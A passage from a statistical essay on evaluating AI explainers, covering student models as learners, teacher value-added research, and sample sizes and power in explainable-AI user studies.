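| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 33% |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 68.2 | 79.5 | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 5.2 | 24% |
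| gemini-3-flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 4.8 | 23% |

The two strongest students gained less than half as many points as the others. Normalizing reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. These two students made about a sixth as many predictions as the others, so some of the difference could come from which questions they saw.

Without an explanation, students too often predicted that the tested model would change its answer, and much of the explanations' effect was to correct this error. Qwen3-32B predicted a change in 38.8 percent of cases where none occurred, and explanations lowered this to 20.4 percent. The stronger students made the error less often to begin with, which probably accounts for part of their smaller gain.

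Each of the three open students made over 120,000 predictions, so the published interval for each student's accuracy with explanations is about half a point wide. But the gains vary more across all five students, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The average gain is 8.8 points, with an interval from about 4.5 to 13.2 if the five are treated as a sample of possible students. Explanations clearly help such students, but the size of the gain for another student is much less certain.

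Rankings of the tested models were more stable. Mayne and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.75 between the five students' rankings, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of students. For groups of four students, W was 0.95, but any two such groups share three members, so their rankings would agree closely anyway.

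### When an explainer suits some students better than others

The standard deviation of 4 points across student models was an assumption about the size of the individual explainer effect, also called an explainer-by-learner interaction. If this interaction were small, one student model would be nearly as informative as ten.

In Yang and colleagues' grid of 11 teachers and five students, Magistral-Small's lead over Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus varied from 8 to 15 points depending on the student. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 3 points between students, which isn't small, though some of it is variation between runs.

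The transfer-utility results give a second estimate. On each dataset, the rankings of the 12 explainers by Phi-3-Mini, Llama-3.2-1B and a third student, OLMo-3-7B, correlated at about 0.86 on average. Roytburg and colleagues reasonably call this consistent. For a shortfall between two particular explainers, however, the variance across students is

2 × (1 − correlation) × variance between explainers

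With the variances from the published scores, the standard deviation is about 5 points on MATH, 4 on GPQA and 3 on LSAT. The calculation is rough because it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, but it suggests that students can agree well about a whole ranking and still disagree about a 5-point difference within it.

Some of the interaction depends on whether the explainer and student belong to the same model family. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced Phi-3-Mini with the larger Qwen2.5-14B on 151 MATH problems, transfer utility rose by 33 points for the four explainers built on Qwen models and by 24 points for the other eight. An extra 9 points would more than offset a 5-point shortfall. Using more Qwen students wouldn't help, since they would probably also benefit more from Qwen explainers. In Mayne and colleagues' results, the Gemma student also seemed to benefit more from explanations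 by Gemma models, but the two OpenAI students did not benefit more from explanations by GPT-5 models.

An evaluator should therefore choose students from several families, preferably unrelated to the explainers, and report the shortfall for each student separately. If the tested model outperforms the other explainers only with students from its own family, its explanations may suit students that already resemble it.

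### Whether models can stand in for people

All of this depends on student models responding to the explanations, and Poché and colleagues found signs that they often don't. The researchers had four models, with up to about 15 billion parameters, predict the outputs of text classifiers after seeing concepts, word importances or written reasons.

Three of the four students did slightly better with explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse. Most predictions stayed the same whatever the prompt contained. Some scores exceeded 70 percent without examples or explanations, which required students to match at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. On IMDB film reviews, the students almost always answered correctly, although the classifier had been wrong on half of the items.

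Students averaged 71.2 percent with each of two techniques for explaining a classifier of professions. This is especially awkward for the method because one technique explained "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", and the other with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Explicitly telling the students to reproduce the classifier's output, even when their own answers differed, generally lowered their scores.

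Poché and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the explanations go unused. The gains were clearest on emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a student can rely less on what it already knows.

Testing students on answers that the explanation can't change lowers statistical power. If an explanation can change only a fifth of a student's answers, a 5-point shortfall on those answers shrinks to 1 point overall, and detecting it takes 25 times as many students. An evaluator who doesn't notice this may run a very large number of tests, find a difference close to zero with a narrow interval, and conclude that the explainers are equally good.

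Besides adding a dummy explanation whenever the class names are hidden, Poché and colleagues recommend several controls:

- include many items that the tested model gets wrong
- use several student models, report each separately and favour the better ones
- use enough seeds, and report the size of effects as well as their significance
- choose new or difficult tasks that students can't solve from prior knowledge.

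The advice to favour better models needs some care, because the strongest students in Mayne and colleagues' study had the least to gain. But very weak students may be unable to use an explanation at all. When Roytburg and colleagues inserted errors into MATH traces, Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance at telling right from wrong. The most informative student often fails alone and often succeeds with a good explanation, and a pilot with a reference explainer can identify it.

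These controls make the test a better measure of what models learn, but they don't establish that people would learn the same. In Hong and Roth's study, model judges agreed with human volunteers only about 60 percent of the time, and stronger judges gained less from explanations. For yes/no predictions, 60 percent is little better than chance. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and a person who is right 62 percent of the time would agree on about 57 percent of the questions even if their mistakes were unrelated.

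Models and people could also rank explainers differently because a model reads thousands of tokens without getting tired or skipping ahead. Long, repetitive traces scored well on transfer utility, but a person may give up before finding the decisive step in 5,000 tokens of second thoughts. Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, which they list as a limitation.

An evaluator could check whether scores from model learners predict scores from people by having both learn from the same explainers and correlating the average scores. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, explainers differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 50 people learn from each one. Noise in the human averages lowers the expected correlation to about 0.59, and detecting it with 80 percent power takes about 20 explainers, or 1,000 people. Comparing the model with one engineer directly takes only 410 people, so the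 check makes sense only for someone who plans to test many explainers on the same kind of task.

Until someone has done this for the task, student models are more useful for finding faults than for certifying that an explanation has none. They can cheaply pick out explanations that leak answers or mislead every reader, and the evaluator can then test the doubtful ones on people. The problem doesn't arise when the intended reader is a model, such as a small monitor that checks a larger model's reasoning, because the evaluator can and should test the monitor itself, with enough runs to average out its randomness.

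## What school records show about picking out weak teachers

Experiments on explanations have rarely tested more than a few hundred people. School districts have test scores for millions of pupils and records of who taught them. Economists have used such data since the 1970s to estimate how good individual teachers are. A teacher has perhaps 27 pupils a year, and pupils differ far more from one another than teachers do. Using their scores to decide whether the teacher is weak is much like deciding whether a model explains circuits badly, except that nobody assigned the pupils at random.

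### Estimating one teacher's contribution

A teacher's value-added is their effect on pupils' test scores relative to that of an average teacher. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) estimated value-added in three steps, using about 18 million test scores from a large American school district.

1. Predict each pupil's score from the previous year's math and English scores and from other school records, such as age and absences. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.
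2. Average what is left over all the pupils in a teacher's class.
3. Combine the averages from the teacher's classes, giving recent ones more weight, and shrink the result toward zero to allow for chance.

In the first step, they work out the prediction by comparing pupils who had the same teacher. If they compared pupils across teachers, and good teachers tended to get high-scoring pupils, the prediction based on pupils would include part of what the teachers had achieved.

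Results are in pupil standard deviations, where 1 is the standard deviation of scores among all pupils in a grade. Actual scores in this sample have a standard deviation of about 0.9, and the differences between actual and predicted scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The prediction therefore removes about 70 percent of the variance, as much as a pretest with a correlation of about 0.83 would in the circuit study.

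### How much teachers differ

Class averages would vary even if all teachers were equally good. In *The Impact of Individual Teachers on Student Achievement*, Rockoff (2004) separated this chance variation from real differences between teachers, using data on about 10,000 pupils and almost 300 teachers in two New Jersey districts. He compared the scores of the same pupils under different teachers. The standard deviation of his raw estimates of teachers' effects was 0.20 to 0.30, depending on the test. After he removed sampling error, it was 0.08 to 0.11. In math, real differences made up about 11 to 15 percent of the variance in the raw estimates.

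In *Teachers, Schools, and Academic Achievement*, Rivkin, Hanushek and Kain (2005) used Texas records and counted only differences between teachers within the same school, which gives a lower bound on how much teachers differ overall. Even so, they concluded that teachers have powerful effects on both reading and math. The table lists the standard deviations between teachers estimated by Rockoff and by Chetty and colleagues.

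| Study | Pupils | Spread in math | Spread in reading or English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockoff | New Jersey, elementary | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.11 |
| Chetty and colleagues | Large city, elementary | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Chetty and colleagues | Large city, middle school | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Teachers may differ more in other districts. Chetty and colleagues cite a study that applied their method in Los Angeles and found much larger differences between teachers than they found in the district they studied.

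Scores on the circuit test have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a spread of 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations would be 1.8 to 2.9 points, less than the 4 points assumed for engineers. If engineers differed no more than teachers do, a model would count as unusually poor once its shortfall exceeded 3 to 5 points, instead of 6.6, and a 5-point shortfall would be unusual as well as undesirable. But I expect explainers to make more difference on the circuit test than teachers do on a school test, because the circuit test covers only what the explainers taught, while a school test covers a year's work, some of which pupils learn at home or already knew.

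### How much one class can reveal

The reliability of a class average is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between teachers. In the simplest version,

reliability = teacher variance / (teacher variance + pupil variance / class size)

Chetty and colleagues estimate that, after subtracting predicted scores, middle-school math scores have a standard deviation of 0.134 between teachers and 0.466 between pupils in the same class. The variances are 0.018 and 0.217, so a class of 27 has a reliability of 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.217 / 27), or 69 percent. Three such classes, taught in successive years, contain 81 pupils and raise the reliability to 87 percent.

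These figures are too optimistic, because some luck affects a whole class at once. A disruptive pupil or a noisy test day can lower everyone's score, and averaging over classmates won't remove the effect. Chetty and colleagues estimate that such class shocks have a standard deviation of 0.116, nearly as large as the spread between teachers. Adding their variance to the formula gives

reliability = teacher variance / (teacher variance + (class variance + pupil variance / class size) / number of classes)

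One class of 27 pupils now gives a reliability of 46 percent, and three classes give 71 percent. A single class would reach only 57 percent even with unlimited pupils, so three classes of 27 are more reliable than one class of any size.

The third step of the estimation uses this reliability. If a teacher's pupils average 0.20 below their predicted scores, the best estimate of the teacher's effect is about −0.09 after one class and −0.14 after three. Because teaching changes over time, old records are less informative about current teaching than the formula implies. In elementary math, a teacher's class averages correlated at 0.43 when one year apart but at only 0.25 when seven years apart.

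Critics of value-added emphasize this instability. In a 2010 brief, the Economic Policy Institute reported that fewer than a third of the teachers ranked in the top 20 percent one year were there the next. If the estimates follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a year-to-year correlation of about 0.3 or slightly less. The correlations in Chetty and colleagues' data range from 0.23 to 0.48, depending on the subject and school level, so both sides describe similar amounts of noise.

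American RadioWorks' *Testing Teachers* reports that in San Diego, 13 percent of the teachers with the smallest gains one year were among those with the largest gains the next. Heather Hill, a Harvard researcher, called this inexplicable, and it would be hard to explain as a change in their teaching. But if the groups were fifths of all teachers, chance alone would move 20 percent of the lowest group to the top, and a correlation of about 0.2 between the two years' gains would move 13 percent.

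### How often the wrong teacher is flagged

Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, calculated how often a school system would misjudge teachers in the upper elementary grades. In their scheme, the system estimates each teacher's effect from pupils' test score gains and tests whether it differs significantly from the district average. With one year of data, the system would wrongly flag about 35 percent of average teachers and overlook about 35 percent of the weak teachers it was meant to find. With three years of data, both error rates fall to about 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin.

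These rates depend on the cut-off and on how far below average a teacher must be to count as weak. The two errors are equally common when the cut-off is halfway between an average teacher and a weak one. On a bell curve, error rates of 35 percent then mean the two teachers are 0.77 standard errors apart, and rates of 25 percent mean they are 1.35 apart. The second distance is about √3 times the first, as expected if three years of independent data shrink the standard error by a factor of √3.

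With the middle-school math figures, including class shocks, both distances correspond to a teacher about 0.11 pupil standard deviations below average, or worse than roughly 80 percent of teachers. The gap behind Schochet and Chiang's own rates is probably larger because they use gains, which contain noise from two tests.

The cut-off in this calculation is much more lenient than the usual 5 percent significance level. At 5 percent, the system would flag few average teachers, but it would catch the weak teacher only about 12 percent of the time with one class and 27 percent with three. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 13 classes, and by then the teacher might have improved.

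Schochet and Chiang also give overall error rates of 20 percent with one year of data and 10 percent with three. These are lower because they cover teachers at every level, including those far enough from average that mistakes are rare. Even at these rates, many of the teachers flagged as weak would not be. Suppose that 100 of a district's 1,000 teachers are weak and that the overall rates apply to everyone. With one year of data, the district would flag 80 weak teachers and 180 others. With three years, it would flag 90 weak teachers and 90 others.

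#### The case for using the estimates anyway

Defenders of value-added accept that it misclassifies teachers but ask how the alternatives compare. In *Evaluating Teachers*, Glazerman, Loeb and colleagues (2010) compare its reliability with the level accepted in other fields' evaluations of people, and with teacher evaluations that leave it out. They also distinguish the harm an error does to the teacher from the harm it does to pupils. According to NCTQ's *The value of value added*, they think people worry too much about average teachers being rated ineffective and too little about ineffective teachers being rated effective.

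The second kind of error, failing to identify a weak teacher, was common in existing systems. Glazerman, Goldhaber and colleagues (2010), in *Value-Added*, cite a study of 12 districts in four states. The districts that used only two ratings judged more than 99 percent of teachers satisfactory. If 10 percent of the teachers in these districts were weak, the ratings missed at least nine in ten of them. Value-added estimates based on three years of data would miss far fewer.

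This is a good argument for including the estimates in an evaluation, but it doesn't make an individual flag more trustworthy. Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers* itself treats whether to include value-added scores and what personnel decisions to base on them as separate questions. Frequent wrong flags do little harm if they lead only to classroom visits, but a lot of harm if they lead to dismissals.

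An evaluator of AI explainers faces the same choice. If flagging an explainer only leads to a second study with another few hundred learners, a lenient cut-off is sensible, provided those learners are new and the evaluator reports the two results separately, because the first is probably exaggerated.

### When pupils are not assigned at random

More data would reduce all the errors above, but not the bias that arises when some teachers get pupils who would have improved faster with any teacher. An Economic Policy Institute brief describes how Jesse Rothstein tested for this bias by running the method backwards. He found that pupils' fifth-grade teachers predicted their fourth-grade scores. A teacher can't affect scores from the year before, so the brief concluded that the estimates must reflect something other than teachers' effectiveness.

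Chetty and colleagues found the same grouping of pupils by earlier gains in their data, but argue that it does little harm. They define forecast bias as the share of a predicted difference between teachers that would not appear if pupils were assigned at random. For example, if one teacher is predicted to raise scores by 0.10 more than another, but the difference under random assignment would be only 0.08, forecast bias is 20 percent.

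Chetty and colleagues couldn't assign pupils at random, so they used staff changes. When a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next group of fourth-graders should score lower than the last, by the amount the ratings predict. Few parents will move a child to another school because one teacher has left, so the two groups of pupils should otherwise be similar. The researchers computed the ratings without data from the two years they compared, so that luck in those years' scores wouldn't also affect the ratings.

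Scores changed almost exactly as predicted. The estimated forecast bias was 2.6 percent, with an upper limit of 9.1 percent. When Chetty and colleagues left out pupils' earlier test scores, the estimated bias rose above 40 percent. Ranking teachers by their pupils' results alone would therefore be badly misleading, but adjusting for earlier scores seems to remove most of the bias. Parents' income and other family characteristics added almost nothing once the model included earlier scores.

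This is strong evidence that the ratings are accurate on average, but it can't show that each rating is fair, because overrated and underrated teachers could partly offset one another. Chetty and colleagues think individual ratings are unlikely to be biased if the forecasts are not, because the errors would have to cancel almost exactly. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, found that researchers still disagreed about how to use the estimates but were converging on several of the technical questions.

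### What changes when the explainer is a model

An evaluator can avoid most of this work by assigning learners to AI explainers at random. Earlier scores then make the comparison more precise, but it is fair without them.

A model can also teach as many learners as the evaluator can recruit. If the standard deviation between explainers is 4 points, testing 27 learners on the 20-item circuit test gives a reliability of 57 percent, and testing 1,000 gives 98 percent. A teacher would need decades to teach that many pupils, and their teaching would change over that time. The evaluator can keep using one version of a model, although a provider's update may change how well it explains. Thousands of people can also read a human reference explainer's written explanations, but an engineer who teaches in person has the same limits as a schoolteacher.

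A model writes different explanations each time, and one set may happen to be clearer than the next. If every learner reads the same set, its clarity affects all their scores, just as a class shock such as a noisy test day affects a whole class. Suppose that sets by the same model differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. Teaching 1,000 learners from one set then gives a reliability of only 63 percent, while using 20 sets with 50 learners each gives 95 percent. Generating more sets takes little effort, so there is no reason to rely on one unless learners will only ever see that set.

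Even with unlimited learners for each model, the evaluator has to consider how many of the models are likely to be faulty. If only 1 in 100 has a serious fault, a procedure that wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models and catches 80 percent of faulty ones will flag about six sound models for each faulty one. Schools can do little about this except wait another year for more data, but an evaluator can immediately test the flagged models' explanations on new learners.

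## How researchers choose sample sizes, and whether power is the right aim

Most researchers who test AI explanations on people do not justify their sample size. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. In 194 of them (88 percent), the researchers gave no justification, even though Peters and Carman counted a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies as one. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis.

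Studies that gave a reason for their sample size tended to be larger, but the correlation was only 0.18 and may exist because well-funded teams plan more carefully. Of the 150 papers with conclusions about users or people in general, 127 gave no reason for their sample size. Among the quantitative studies, Peters and Carman found no evidence that broader conclusions came with larger samples.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted how many papers test explanations on people. They searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 128 of these, or 0.7 percent, both mentioned human testing in the title or abstract and did some. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part. The true share is probably well above 0.7 percent, because the search terms included "user test" and "human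 evaluation" but not "user study", the usual name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers in which one in five tested with users.

### How large the studies are

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) examined 97 papers from five years of leading conferences. About 55 percent used a between-subject design, 30 percent a within-subject design and 15 percent a mixture. Between-subject studies usually had at least 30 participants, and the largest had 1,250 people in five conditions. Researchers often chose within-subject designs when they needed experts. One such study had 14 medical professionals, and another had five radiologists. If there were no carryover, 14 learners would be enough to detect a shortfall of about 14 points in the circuit crossover.

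Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies published between 2016 and 2024 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. Nearly half of the studies used mixed designs, 22 percent were purely between-subject, and another 22 percent were purely within-subject. Only 53 percent reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed.

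*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports an average of 34.5 users per study. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 users or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged the small sample as a limitation. Small samples are also normal in the wider field of human-computer interaction. A 2016 count for CHI, the field's leading conference, found a median of 20 participants and a 75th percentile of 46.

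The table shows what samples of these sizes could detect in the circuit study if the evaluator divided them equally between the model and the engineer.

| Sample | Learners per group | Detectable shortfall, points |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the most in 21 healthcare studies | 8 | 25 |
| 20, median at CHI | 10 | 23 |
| 30, usual minimum for between-subject studies | 15 | 18 |
| 46, 75th percentile at CHI | 23 | 15 |
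| 500, two conditions of the largest between-subject study | 250 | 4.5 |

Other research on people and computers has the same problem. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) estimated the highest power each study could have had if it had used its whole sample to compare two groups once. About half of the studies reached 80 percent power for a medium effect, but almost none did for a small one. By the usual convention, a small effect is 0.2 standard deviations and a medium one is 0.5. A 5-point shortfall on the circuit test is 0.28 standard deviations, which is closer to small.

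### Power analyses that start from a default

The quality of a power analysis depends on the effect size entered into it, and many researchers use a conventional value. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used the "default" effect size of f = 0.25 in the program G*Power, which gave 244 participants for four groups. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used the same value and got 318 participants for six conditions. The effect size f is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within groups. With two groups, 0.25 means that the averages differ by half a standard deviation, or about 9 points on the circuit test.

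An evaluator who used this default would recruit 63 learners per group and have about 34 percent power to detect a 5-point shortfall, but would still report a power analysis with 80 percent power. Peters and Carman would have counted this study's sample size as justified, so their 12 percent of studies with a justification probably includes some that were too small for the effects the researchers were looking for.

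*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) is a better example because it gives the detectable difference in percentage points. It compared four groups of about 50 people, and each group received explanations with a different degree of correctness. The planned power was 80 percent to detect a difference of 8.6 points in a one-sided test. That implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between participants, close to the 18 in the circuit study. A reader can see that 50 people per group are too few to detect a 5-point difference with the same power.

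Software doesn't prevent mistakes either. Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026), in *PowerMeter*, gave 60 computer science students a study description that specified the test, the significance level and the power. Of the 29 who used G*Power, only 14 set everything correctly. A common mistake was choosing a one-sided instead of a two-sided test, which in the circuit study would give 162 learners per group instead of 205. Students who used ChatGPT 4o, now an old model, nearly always got these settings right. But ChatGPT often assumed an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and made up a difference in scores to match.

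### The case for stricter tests

Researchers disagree about whether better power calculations are what the field needs. They mostly argue about trials that measure how much access to AI helps people do a task, but their arguments also apply to comparisons of explainers.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper from May 2026, sets out 33 guidelines. For new claims about what AI causes, it recommends a significance level of 0.005, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It also asks researchers to report effect sizes with confidence intervals and to state, before the analysis, how large an effect must be to matter in practice. Researchers with no better information should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, or 5.4 to 7.2 points on the circuit test.

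These planning values suit the circuit study much better than the usual default. The stricter significance level of 0.005 is harder to justify, because it makes false positives rarer but missed shortfalls more common. With 205 learners per group, moving from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the power to detect a 5-point shortfall from 80 to 50 percent, and restoring it takes 348 learners per group. If a significant result only leads to a second study, 0.05 is strict enough. For a public claim that a model withholds what it knows, 0.005 seems reasonable, because such a claim could do lasting damage if wrong.

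The stricter significance level also doesn't protect an evaluator who finds no shortfall, because it makes non-significant results more common whether or not the explainers are equally good. The guidelines suggest considering an equivalence test in such cases. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research.

### The case for description

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed all three days of work.

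If ChatGPT made no difference, the two groups' success counts would still differ by at least two about half the time. With five people per group, only a difference of four or five is significant at the 5 percent level. Even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the P value would have been 0.008, which is too high for the 2026 guidelines.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for such studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, success is hard to measure, and regulators don't currently use the results for a yes-or-no decision. The researchers would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the system. In early trials, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice often told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have,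 which a pass rate would not have revealed.

The argument from variation is weak when the aim is to compare explainers, because watching learners closely doesn't remove the differences between them. If the quicker learners happen to get the engineer's explanations, an observer will see those who got the model's explanations struggle and may find plausible reasons in the model's text, even though the two explainers are equally good.

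Only some studies inform a decision. A company might use one to choose between a model and its engineers as trainers, and an evaluator might use one to decide whether to clear a model or investigate it further. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that AI developers already cite tests of dangerous capabilities to support claims about how risky their models are. Anyone who relies on a comparison this way needs to know how easily chance could have produced its result.

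Description is much better for finding out why an explanation fails. In Sixt and colleagues' experiment, people's written answers, not their scores, suggested why counterfactual pictures had misled them. This kind of work needs few learners if the fault is common. If an unclear step confuses 30 percent of learners, an observer who watches ten has a 97 percent chance of seeing the confusion at least once. For a fault that affects 5 percent, the chance is 40 percent. The observer should also watch people who learn from the reference explainers, since they may get stuck at the same step.

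Romero-Severson and colleagues propose making the group with AI about as large as 1 divided by the probability that a real user would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1 percent, the group needs about 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that occur about 1 percent of the time. However, a group of 100 gives only a 63 percent chance of seeing even one such success, and a single success wouldn't show that the AI caused it. Romero-Severson and colleagues also accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal.

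The two positions differ less than they seem to, because researchers following the 2026 guidelines should also collect interviews, screen recordings and chat logs. An evaluator can watch a few learners before the main study, correct misleading test questions, and ask everyone in the main study to write down how they reached one or two of their answers.

### What learners cost

Much of the disagreement comes from the time and money that studies with participants require. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a laboratory study takes weeks to months, too long to repeat for every new model. They suggest running a few large studies, perhaps through a consortium, and using the results to build tests that developers can run on models without human participants. Laboratories can't recruit hundreds of participants per model, so a small team working in one may contribute most by describing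 what it observes.

People who read explanations online cost far less. *Explanation Navigator* paid participants $6.10 for about 15 minutes, or $24.40 an hour, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* paid £3 for about 20 minutes, or £9 an hour. With separate groups, the circuit study takes 342 hours of learners' time, which would cost about $8,300 at the first rate or £3,100 at the second. A significance level of 0.005 would raise that to about $14,200 or £5,200. These amounts exclude recruitment fees and the researchers' time, but they are small compared with the cost of developing a model, so a developer would find it hard to argue that such a study was too expensive.

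### When a small study finds nothing

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers automated tests of models, but its appendix gives preliminary advice on studies with people. It allows for small samples when cost makes them necessary, and asks evaluators to state what the study does and doesn't have the power to show. In the circuit study, an evaluator with 20 learners per group would report that the study could reliably detect only shortfalls of about 16 points or more. Even if the two groups had the same average, the interval would include a shortfall of 11 points.

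This advice is sensible for any study and easy to follow. But STREAM only addresses reporting, so an evaluator can follow it and still run a study that was unlikely to detect an effect. Readers may also remember "no significant difference" and forget the qualification. Müller found null effects in 70 percent of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation. She set no minimum sample size, so some of these studies may have been too small to detect real benefits or harm.

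*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) interprets a null result more carefully than most papers do. Its 100 participants showed no strong, consistent preference between versions of a language model. The paper states how much agreement between participants the study had the power to detect, and concludes that any differences are probably subtle rather than absent. It also defends the sample as larger than the CHI median of 20, a poor argument because many of those studies were probably too small as well.

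A misleading null result is most likely when the evaluator would prefer to find no shortfall, as a developer testing its own model might. A study with 20 learners per group misses a 5-point shortfall about 86 percent of the time, so a developer who treats "no significant difference" as a pass has a reason to keep the study small.

STREAM's main checklist for automated tests includes stating which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which suggests a remedy. The circuit evaluator could announce in advance that a 5-point shortfall counts as ruled out only if the whole 95 percent interval lies below 5 points. When the explainers are equally good, a study with 20 learners per group would then rule out the shortfall only about 14 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a study with 205 per group. A developer who wanted the shortfall ruled out would have to run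 the larger study.
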